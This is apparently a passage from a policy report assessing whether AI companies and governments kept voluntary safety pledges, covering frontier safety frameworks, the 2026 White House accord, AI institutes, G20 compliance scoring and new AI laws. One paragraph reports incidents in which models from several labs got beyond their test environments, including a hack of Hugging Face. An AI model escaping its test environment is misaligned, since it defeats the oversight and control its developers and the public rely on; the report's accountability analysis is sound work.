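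| To set thresholds at which severe risks become "intolerable" unless it reduces them | Measurable thresholds in a public document | How much risk is intolerable |
| To have "explicit processes" for models that reach a threshold | A written procedure and records of its use | Whether a model has reached the threshold |
| Not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds | A delayed or cancelled model | Whether its safeguards are good enough |
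| To publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | A dated document | Most of the contents |

Only the promise to publish had a deadline, February 2025, and outsiders can check in minutes whether a company kept it. The promise not to develop or deploy is the most important and the hardest to check. If a company never reports that a model has reached a threshold, outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether none of its models is dangerous enough or the company did not test them thoroughly.

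By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published a framework. The eight that had not were the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and five others. It is unclear how many of the 12 met the deadline, whether the other eight gave reasons for missing it, or how many signatories had published by late 2026.

Some signatories joined late and had less time, but 60% is still a poor result for a document that a company writes itself and that costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. Later counts will be a worse measure of whether companies keep voluntary promises, because California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026.

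Publication is just as patchy among Chinese companies that made similar promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, promised to assess the safety of their models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. As with the White House promises, the companies had promised to run tests, but the survey covered only published results.

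### What the published frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares what the 12 frameworks commit companies to do with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check their judgements.

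Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the 12 on each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria of equal weight, and one company scored 80% and 0% on them while another scored 0% and 60%. The two companies would average 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 70%. For the real frameworks, this "peer ceiling" is 54%.

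| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies could improve without any new science. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored 0% on internal audits. Evaluating risks is harder, and even the best practices combined score only 39%.

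The benchmark includes criteria that the Seoul commitments never required, such as having a chief risk officer. A company can therefore score badly without breaking those commitments, and an 18% score does not mean that it kept 18% of its promises. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the review, and other experts might choose different criteria or weights. The researchers acknowledge that it is a demanding standard for a young industry. They scored what companies had written down, so a company with good unwritten practices would score lower than it deserved, and one that ignored its own policy would score higher.

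The individual criteria are more useful for judging the Seoul commitments. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many of the thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, without saying clearly who would make the final decision. A framework worded this way meets the promise to publish, but outsiders cannot use it to prove that a model should have been held back.

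Several companies also measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. This makes some sense, because a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But if each company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, all of them can end up with weaker safeguards without any of them breaking a promise.

Publishing a policy also doesn't ensure that a company can control its models. By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). All three had published frameworks. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before one such incident, a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Duball recounts in *White House, major AI developers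 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. These incidents provide evidence about practice that a review of documents can't, but they don't prove that a company broke a particular Seoul clause.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic has both kept and withdrawn safety promises, and there are well-documented examples of each. In September 2023 it published the first policy that named dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company would need before a model reached them. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached one of those capabilities, so it applied its stricter safeguards. These gave the model's weights better protection and made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round its safety training.

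This is better evidence than a published policy, because Anthropic applied its rule to a real product and chose the more cautious reading of an unclear result. But Anthropic could still release the model, so the case does not show what it would have done if keeping its promise had meant giving up a product.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems. A company that pauses while its rivals continue loses money and influence, and the world may be no safer because the rivals build the same capabilities anyway.

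The argument has some force, and it is a good reason to want rules that bind every developer. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Although it could hope then that they or governments would adopt similar limits, people understood the promise to hold regardless. A company that will pause only if others do should say so at the start, because a conditional promise is much less useful to anyone relying on it.

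The change worried METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped Anthropic develop the original policy. Its policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for potentially catastrophic risks from AI, and warned that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The change also affects the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Its policy now supports the promise about development less firmly than before. Checking the company only against its current policy would miss this, just as checking Foxconn only against its revised contract would miss most of the Wisconsin shortfall.

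Anthropic at least gave a reason. Stelling and colleagues found that other revisions had made frameworks weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Companies need to update these policies as they learn more about their models, and some changes that look weaker may be improvements. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell which changes are improvements.

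### Whether the promises changed anything

Measuring whether a promise changed a company's conduct is even harder than measuring whether a pledge brought new money, because there is no previous year's budget to use as a baseline.

Anthropic's policy was eight months old when the company signed the Seoul commitments. OpenAI had published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, a few days before the summit. So of the 12 signatories that had published frameworks (60% of the total), at most nine (45%) wrote their first one after the summit. Some of the nine may have been planning a framework before they signed.

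The White House scores raise the same doubt. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The July group's two extra months can't explain much of this gap, since both groups had over 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' ordinary business already fitted the promises better.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes advice on carrying out such promises, so membership may have helped. But its members are also among the largest AI developers, with more staff to test models and write reports.

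Comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign would be more informative, especially with data from before and after the promise. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Published safety tests before | Published safety tests a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies that signed | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| Ten similar companies that did not | 2 | 5 | +3 |

The number of companies publishing tests rose by four among signatories. It also rose by three among companies that didn't sign, perhaps because customers had started to ask for tests. The best estimate of the promise's effect is therefore one additional company rather than four. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the promise, which may be wrong if companies sign because they already plan to publish. The promise may also have influenced companies that didn't sign, in which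 case the estimate is too low.

Comparing signatories with similar non-signatories would be difficult, since most of the leading Western developers signed the Seoul commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit that did not sign, also published a safety framework, with Concordia AI, in July 2025. This suggests that some signatories might have published frameworks without the summit, although the laboratory may have been following the signatories' example.

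If many companies published in the last weeks before the Paris summit, the deadline probably affected the timing, even if they had planned to publish eventually. Internal records would be stronger evidence, such as a budget request for new tests that cites the promise, or a decision to delay a model because of it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the promise's effect, so the reports would need dates and documents that outsiders could check.

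Anthropic has a web page that matches its promises to its actions. The page is useful partly because it shows where one action counts towards several promises. For example, a single round of outside testing can count towards the White House promises, the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct. That is legitimate, but anyone who adds up the promises kept would count the same tests three times, much as donors count one grant towards both their aid and climate targets.

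The frameworks may have had their largest effect through laws that the EU, California and New York later modelled on them, but it is hard to say how much of that effect came from the summit and how much from the companies that had published policies before it.

### The promises companies made in 2026

Leading AI companies made at least three more sets of promises in 2026, and they differ greatly in how easily anyone can check them.

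| Promise | What outsiders could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February | Published data on how people use AI, and test results in more languages | How much data or how many languages would be enough |
| White House accord, September | Whether each company has a safety team, an auditor and a board committee | What the auditors must examine, and by when |
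| Dumfries House Principles, December | Very little | What would count as a breach |

At the New Delhi summit, companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to improve tests of how well their models work in different languages and cultures, especially in poorer countries. Both promises can produce visible results, such as a data set or a table of test scores. But they are mostly about making AI useful, and a company could keep both without making a dangerous model any safer.

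It is unclear whether companies had published anything specifically to meet these commitments by late 2026. A new report on AI use would not settle whether the promise had an effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such data in 2025, before the summit. Test results in languages that a company had never covered would be better evidence of a change.

The September accord, which President Trump and six companies signed at the White House, has more to do with safety. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Its text gives each company responsibility for developing its own technology safely, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. According to Mascellino, each company should have four layers of oversight:

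- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The outside auditors and board committees could be a real addition, because many of the earlier frameworks contained little on governance. The internal teams may add less, because a company that already has a safety team could just name that team.

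The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

It originally had no deadlines either. The companies agreed on some with a White House task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

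| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To set up an internal team that monitors model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | To hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To "aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

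The dates make the accord much easier to check, but mostly for whether the promised measures exist. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. Because the companies promised only to "aim to" hold the committee meeting, a company that held no meeting could still say it had kept its word. The companies and the government had also not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the American outlet Semafor.

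The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define independence or set rules for conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by hiring the firm that designed its controls, limiting the audit to a few minor risks and publishing a favourable report. It could also keep it by paying experts with no other ties to the company for a thorough examination. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is clear from the accord's own terms.

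A useful record of this promise would include the auditor's name, its other business with the company, which models and risks it examined, and the date and findings of its report. If a company announced only that it had hired an auditor, it would have met the deadline, but nobody could tell whether its controls worked.

The Dumfries House Principles are the hardest of the three to check. They came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", stays under human control, and respects fairness, human dignity and the environment.

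It was unclear in early December whether the principles bound the companies at all. Nearly every large developer already claims to build safe and honest models, so a company could sign without changing anything. The principles could still have some influence, for instance if employees or investors cite them when arguing over a risky release. To make the principles checkable, the companies would have to add specific promises, such as publishing how much electricity and water their data centres use each year.

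## Whether governments keep summit promises and turn them into law

Governments have mostly kept the AI summit promises that involved setting something up. They created safety institutes, joined them into a network and backed an international report on AI risks. They also said in Seoul that they would agree on shared limits for dangerous models, but they did not. Some of what companies promised in Seoul has since become law in the EU and California, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but these laws also had other causes.

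### How researchers score G7 and G20 promises

The closest base rate comes from the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the G20, which also includes China, India and other large economies. After each summit, their leaders publish a communiqué that often contains hundreds of promises. Two research groups at the University of Toronto have checked whether governments kept some of these promises, starting in 1996 for the G7 and 2008 for the G20.

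Analysts choose a few promises from the communiqué, then search public documents and news reports for what each member did about them over roughly the next year. A member gets +1 for keeping a promise fully, 0 for keeping it partly or having work in progress, and −1 for failing to keep it or doing the opposite. The groups average these scores and turn the result into a percentage:

Percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

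A country that partly keeps every promise therefore scores 50%, as does a country that keeps half its promises and breaks the rest. Because partial compliance earns half marks, the percentage is usually well above the share of promises that governments fully kept. The last column below counts only scores of +1.

| G20 summit | Promises checked | Official score | Fully kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi, 2023 | 9 of 290 | 85% | 73% |
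| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 13 of 174 | 70% | 50% |

The New Delhi scores are from *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), and the Rio scores are from *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025). The official scores for all 19 G20 summits from 2008 to 2024 have a simple average of about 76%. The G7's long-run average is 78% overall and 74% for promises on digital subjects, according to *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit in Évian. The G7 Research Group gave members 80% for the promises they made in Canada in 2025.

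These figures are much lower when only full compliance counts. Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, put full compliance at 62% of promises for the G7 and 54% for the G20. The starting estimate for a new G20 promise is therefore a little over a 50% chance that a given member keeps it in full.

A change of government can make even that estimate wrong. The United States scored 94% on the New Delhi promises and 27% on the Rio promises, the lowest Rio score of any member. President Biden agreed to the Rio declaration, but President Trump was in office for most of the period that Wu and Kaur checked.

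### Why the 2023 promise on AI scored 100%

At New Delhi, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". All 20 members scored +1 on this promise, the only one of the nine to get 100%.

Members would have found it hard to score much lower, because full marks only required them to do something for international cooperation and something for talks on governance. Speaking in favour of the aim could count, and Raina and Batra specify that an action "does not have to be a new initiative".

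The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) found that only Argentina and Mexico had fallen short at the halfway point. Argentina had backed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which counted as cooperation, but the analysts found no strong action on governance talks and gave it 0. Its final score was +1, after it joined a group of countries that support voluntary AI principles and took part in adopting a Council of Europe AI treaty.

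The General Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, so nearly every G20 member could have earned the first half of its score by going along with it. The rules also gave credit for plans made before the promise. Britain had announced the Bletchley Park summit in June 2023, three months before the G20 leaders met, yet hosting it would clearly qualify as furthering discussions on AI governance. The 100% score is therefore good evidence that governments kept talking about AI, but almost no evidence that they did so because of the G20 promise.

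Another problem is how analysts select the promises. They checked 3% of those made at New Delhi, and their criteria favour promises that are measurable and that members can at least partly keep within a year. This is sensible for a yearly report, but it probably leaves out some of the hardest promises. Analysts can also choose an easy promise. Including the AI promise raised the New Delhi score from 83% to 85%. None of the 13 promises they checked from Rio was about AI.

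Rapson and Kirton found that G20 members were less likely to keep promises that mentioned money or a date. They report their effects as percentages, which must be changes in odds, because the largest is a 110% increase and would raise a 54% probability above 100%. The table applies some of these effects to a promise that would otherwise have a 54% chance of being kept.

| Feature of the promise | Effect on the odds | Chance of full compliance |
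|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 54% |
| Mentions money to be raised | −55% | 35% |
| Mentions a date | −40% | 41% |
| Uses more binding language | +37% | 62% |
| The member hosts the summit | +46% | 63% |

Part of the difference between promises with and without dates probably comes from how easy they are to check. An analyst can easily see that a country has missed a deadline, but can hardly prove that it failed to "further discussions". Promises with dates may also be more ambitious. The difference is therefore not a good reason for governments to avoid dates. Together, all the features that Rapson and Kirton tested explain only about 8% of the variation in G20 compliance, so these figures should change an estimate only modestly.

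### What became of governments' promises at AI summits

Five promises from Bletchley Park and Seoul are specific enough to score in the same way. The scores below are rough judgements, not Toronto's.

| Promise | Position in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| National AI safety institutes | Several countries have one, though some changed their names and aims | +1 |
| An international network of institutes | Ten members and a first guidance document | +1 |
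| An international scientific report | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 | +1 |
| Shared thresholds for severe risks | No agreed set | −1 |
| Government-backed testing before release | Happens, but companies can refuse | 0 |

The average is +0.4, or 70%, the same as for the Rio promises. A more generous analyst might score the thresholds 0 because governments discussed them, which would raise the average to 80%. Governments did better on promises that only required them to create an institution or publish something than on promises that would have limited what they or the companies could do.

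#### The institutes and their money

Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, is the strongest result. It grew out of a task force with £100 million of public money. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

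The latest British budget allocated another £500 million to AI testing and cyber defence, on top of £200 million from the last spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But the money also has to pay for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Crediting the institute with all £700 million would therefore overstate its funding, just as counting the whole cost of a water system as climate finance overstates climate spending.

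The American institute started with much less, as Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. CIO Dive reported that proposed budget cuts and staff departures had by then raised doubts about the capacity of its parent agency, NIST. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its stated job is to be industry's main contact in government, reach voluntary agreements and help develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

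The centre has continued its technical work under its new names. NIST lists a joint exercise with the British institute and draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. Anyone tracking summit promises who looked only for an "AI Safety Institute" in Washington would wrongly conclude that the government had closed it.

The more serious change may be a loss of independence. A *Wall Street Journal* headline from June 2026, cited in the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), reported that the White House was reining in the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, part of the Commerce Department, had been told to report informally to a White House office. A bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), devotes a subtitle to the centre.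 A basis in law would make the centre harder for a president to close, but would not necessarily protect it from White House pressure.

#### The network and the scientific report

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU said they would work towards a network of institutes, which began work in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They completed their first document on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

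The network has therefore produced guidance, two years after the promise, but its members don't have to follow it. Much of the practical cooperation is still between pairs of countries. In October, for example, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

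The scientific report is the clearest success. At Bletchley Park, governments backed a review of the evidence on AI risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit. Full editions, titled the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025 and February 2026, before the summits in Paris and New Delhi. The promise had a specific author, product and natural deadline, and governments could keep it without changing their policies.

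#### The thresholds that never arrived

At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks, such as a model substantially helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals to discuss at the Paris summit in February 2025.

The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it. There was still no sign of shared thresholds in late 2026, so companies continue to set their own in their safety frameworks. This is the most important failure among the five promises, because without common thresholds two companies could find the same dangerous ability in their models and only one would have to act on it.

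#### Testing that depends on goodwill

Governments said at Bletchley Park that they would play a larger part in having AI models tested. In practice they have, but companies can still refuse testing.

In September 2026, the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute got its access back after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Giving it that power would require legislation.

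American testing is also voluntary. In May 2026 the government announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier ones (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). In June the president issued an order asking companies to share powerful models before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The order created a 30-day review period but gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

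Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August. They had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping some tests secret is reasonable, since the details could help attackers, but the government could publish which models it had tested, and when, without revealing those details.

### How a safety framework became a legal duty

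The Frontier AI Safety Commitments had no penalties, but lawmakers have since turned parts of the same idea into obligations.

| Text | Main duty | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish a framework and keep risks below its thresholds | Framework due February 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; companies that sign the code must also write a framework | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
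| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and comply with it | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". It presumes a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

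The code of practice for the EU AI Act requires signatories to have safety frameworks, which the Act itself does not mention by name. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act, but they must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable.

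That last rule closely resembles the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. The company still makes the first judgement about those risks, but the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw it from the European market.

California instead made companies' published policies enforceable without having to decide what those policies should contain. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can sue a company that ignores its own framework.

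The weakness of SB 53 is that a company can rewrite its policy as long as it publishes and justifies any important change within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would be lawful under SB 53 if the company explained it on time. The disclosure requirement is still an improvement on the silent revisions that reviewers found in other frameworks.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

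The Seoul commitment that would matter most in an emergency is the promise to hold a model back. The EU's code contains a similar provision, but neither state law does.

The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the largest EU fine would be €600 million, or 3% of turnover, while a $1 million fine under the American laws would be about 0.005%. The American laws will therefore probably influence companies more through publicity, lawsuits and the fear of further rules than through fines.

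All of these laws could still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, not the duties on the most capable models. The following month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The administration still opposes binding rules. At the White House in September 2026, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

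### Did the summits lead to the laws?

The companies' Seoul commitments can't have caused the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, because negotiators settled those duties in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit and five months before Seoul. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and EU ministers gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened.

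Work on California's legislation also began before the first summit, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023. In February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, which already required developers to have a written safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and Wiener tried again with a narrower bill, SB 53.

The case that the summits influenced law is stronger for the details of the EU's code. Experts drafted the code after the Seoul summit, and the Act required them to take "international approaches" into account. Bengio, who led the scientific report that governments had backed at Bletchley Park, chaired the group that drafted the code's measures for reducing technical risks. By then, the drafters had about a dozen company frameworks to work from.

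SB 53's drafters explain their reasoning most directly in the bill's opening findings. They write that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and argue for a legal duty because the companies' reporting was inconsistent. This supports the view that voluntary promises helped make the law possible. But the drafters credit the companies' practice rather than a summit, and the leading developers had started publishing frameworks before the Seoul summit.

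The laws would probably have passed without the summits, but their contents might have been different. The Seoul summit spread one tool, the safety framework, to companies that had not used it, which made it easier for lawmakers to require such frameworks and harder for companies to call them impractical. The prospect of regulation may also have influenced the summit commitments, since companies that expected it had a reason to sign something mild first.

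If this is right, the delivery record of a voluntary promise understates its effect when the promise later becomes law, and that effect is hard to attribute to any particular summit. A fair record would list the law as a separate event and note what its drafters said had influenced them.

### A promise that governments can still word properly

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes G20 members will agree to it in 2027, while Britain holds the group's presidency. Nobody has signed it yet, so governments can still word its four "guardrails" so that outsiders can check them. The right-hand column gives possible wordings.

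| Guardrail, in short | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | By the end of 2028, each country names a body with the legal power to suspend a model |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Each country requires reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and publishes a yearly count |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Each country gives a named evaluator a legal right of access before release and lists the models it tested |
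| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | No good equivalent |

The fourth guardrail is more an aim than a promise. A government could survey public confidence, but confidence might rise because of advertising or fall because of an accident in another country.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards could supply some of the missing definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident, and might even revive the work on thresholds. In October the institute stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026), so it will be up to governments to make the standards binding.

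Britain has not given its own AI institute the legal power to require independent checks. It plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One reason to seek agreement first is that a British law alone would do little about models built in California or Hangzhou. But this order leaves the government asking other countries to guarantee checks that it can't require at home. Britain could give the institute a legal right of access before any international agreement, and this would be early evidence that it meant to keep its side of the Compact.

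Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, so agreement will be difficult. Their relations on AI were already worsening by the summer, judging by the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so any member can insist on weaker wording. The easiest agreement for all members to sign would promise more cooperation and discussion, as they did in 2023, and every member would probably score 100% again.

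A Compact with dates and named duties would probably score lower. If its promises were kept in full as often as earlier G20 promises that mentioned a date, each member would have roughly a 40% chance of fully keeping any one of them. At that rate, about eight of the 21 members would still create a working power to suspend a dangerous model, or give outsiders a legal right to test one.

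## How to estimate what a new pledge will deliver

The 40% estimate for the Manchester Compact was based on the record of earlier promises. The same method works for any summit pledge, but a forecast of money also has to allow for double counting, relabelled funds and loans that the recipient will repay.

The forecaster should first write down what counts as delivery and by what date, such as a data centre using 100 megawatts by the end of 2030.

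### Choosing comparable promises

Collins's *The outside view* describes a method from Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which a forecaster identifies similar past projects, finds out how they ended, and places the new project within that range of outcomes. The method protects against vivid stories, which can easily outweigh statistics. In one experiment, 90% of participants chose a treatment with a 90% success rate when it came with a positive anecdote, but only 39% did when the anecdote was negative. Someone who has just read about Foxconn in Wisconsin may likewise be too pessimistic about the next factory.

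Three questions help to narrow the choice of past pledges to compare with: who pays, why, and what exactly they promise. A government's research grant resembles the Syria pledges, while its plan for a new computing centre resembles those for Haiti and Gaza. A company's investment in a data centre it hopes to profit from belongs with other private investments, but its promise to test models belongs with other promises about conduct.

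In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman recalled writing a school textbook with colleagues, who all expected to finish it in about two years. One of them knew that about 40% of similar groups had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He had not used this information in his own forecast. Kahneman advised using more than one reference class, and thinking harder if they disagree.

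Power plants are a useful reference class for data centres, since both need land, permits, financing and a grid connection. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) tracks American power projects whose developers requested a grid connection between 2000 and 2019. By the end of 2024, 19% were operating, developers had withdrawn 72%, and most of the rest were still waiting.

Green hydrogen is closer to AI in another way, because companies announced plants during a boom, before they had enough customers. Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, tracked 190 projects due in 2023. Companies completed 0.3 gigawatts that year, 7% of the 4.3 gigawatts they had announced by 2021. IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation* gives a newer figure of 4%.

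One base rate for promises about conduct comes from corporate emissions targets. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020, of which 633 (61%) met their targets.

The table sets these rates beside the main ones from earlier sections.

| Past promises | Rate | Step counted | When counted | Sample |
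|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to rebuild Haiti | 56% of money | Paid | After 33 months | 55 donors |
| Aid to rebuild Gaza | 51% of money | Paid | After 26 months | 53 participants |
| Grants for Syria and its neighbours, 2024 | 73% of money | Paid | After 7 months | 34 donors |
| Global Fund, 2001–2022 | 96% of money | Paid | After the periods ended | All donors |
| Signed agreements with a World Bank farming fund | 98% of money | Paid | June 2016 | $1.2bn |
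| Indian state summits | 7–44% of money | Invested | Up to 22 years later | 5 counts |
| Chinese clean-technology plants abroad | 49% of money | Built | Up to about a decade later | $173bn of plants |
| US power projects, on asking for a grid connection | 19% of projects, 13% of capacity | Operating | End of 2024 | 19,510 requests |
| US power projects, on signing a grid agreement | 49% of projects, 42% of capacity | Operating | End of 2024 | 3,805 agreements |
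| Green hydrogen plants due in 2023 | 7% of capacity | Finished on time | 2023 | 190 projects |
| Companies' emissions targets for 2020 | 61% of companies | Reported as met | 2021 | 1,041 companies |
| Safety frameworks promised in Seoul | 60% of companies | Published | December 2025 | 20 companies |
| AI promises to the White House | 53% of indicators | Publicly documented | End of 2024 | 16 companies |
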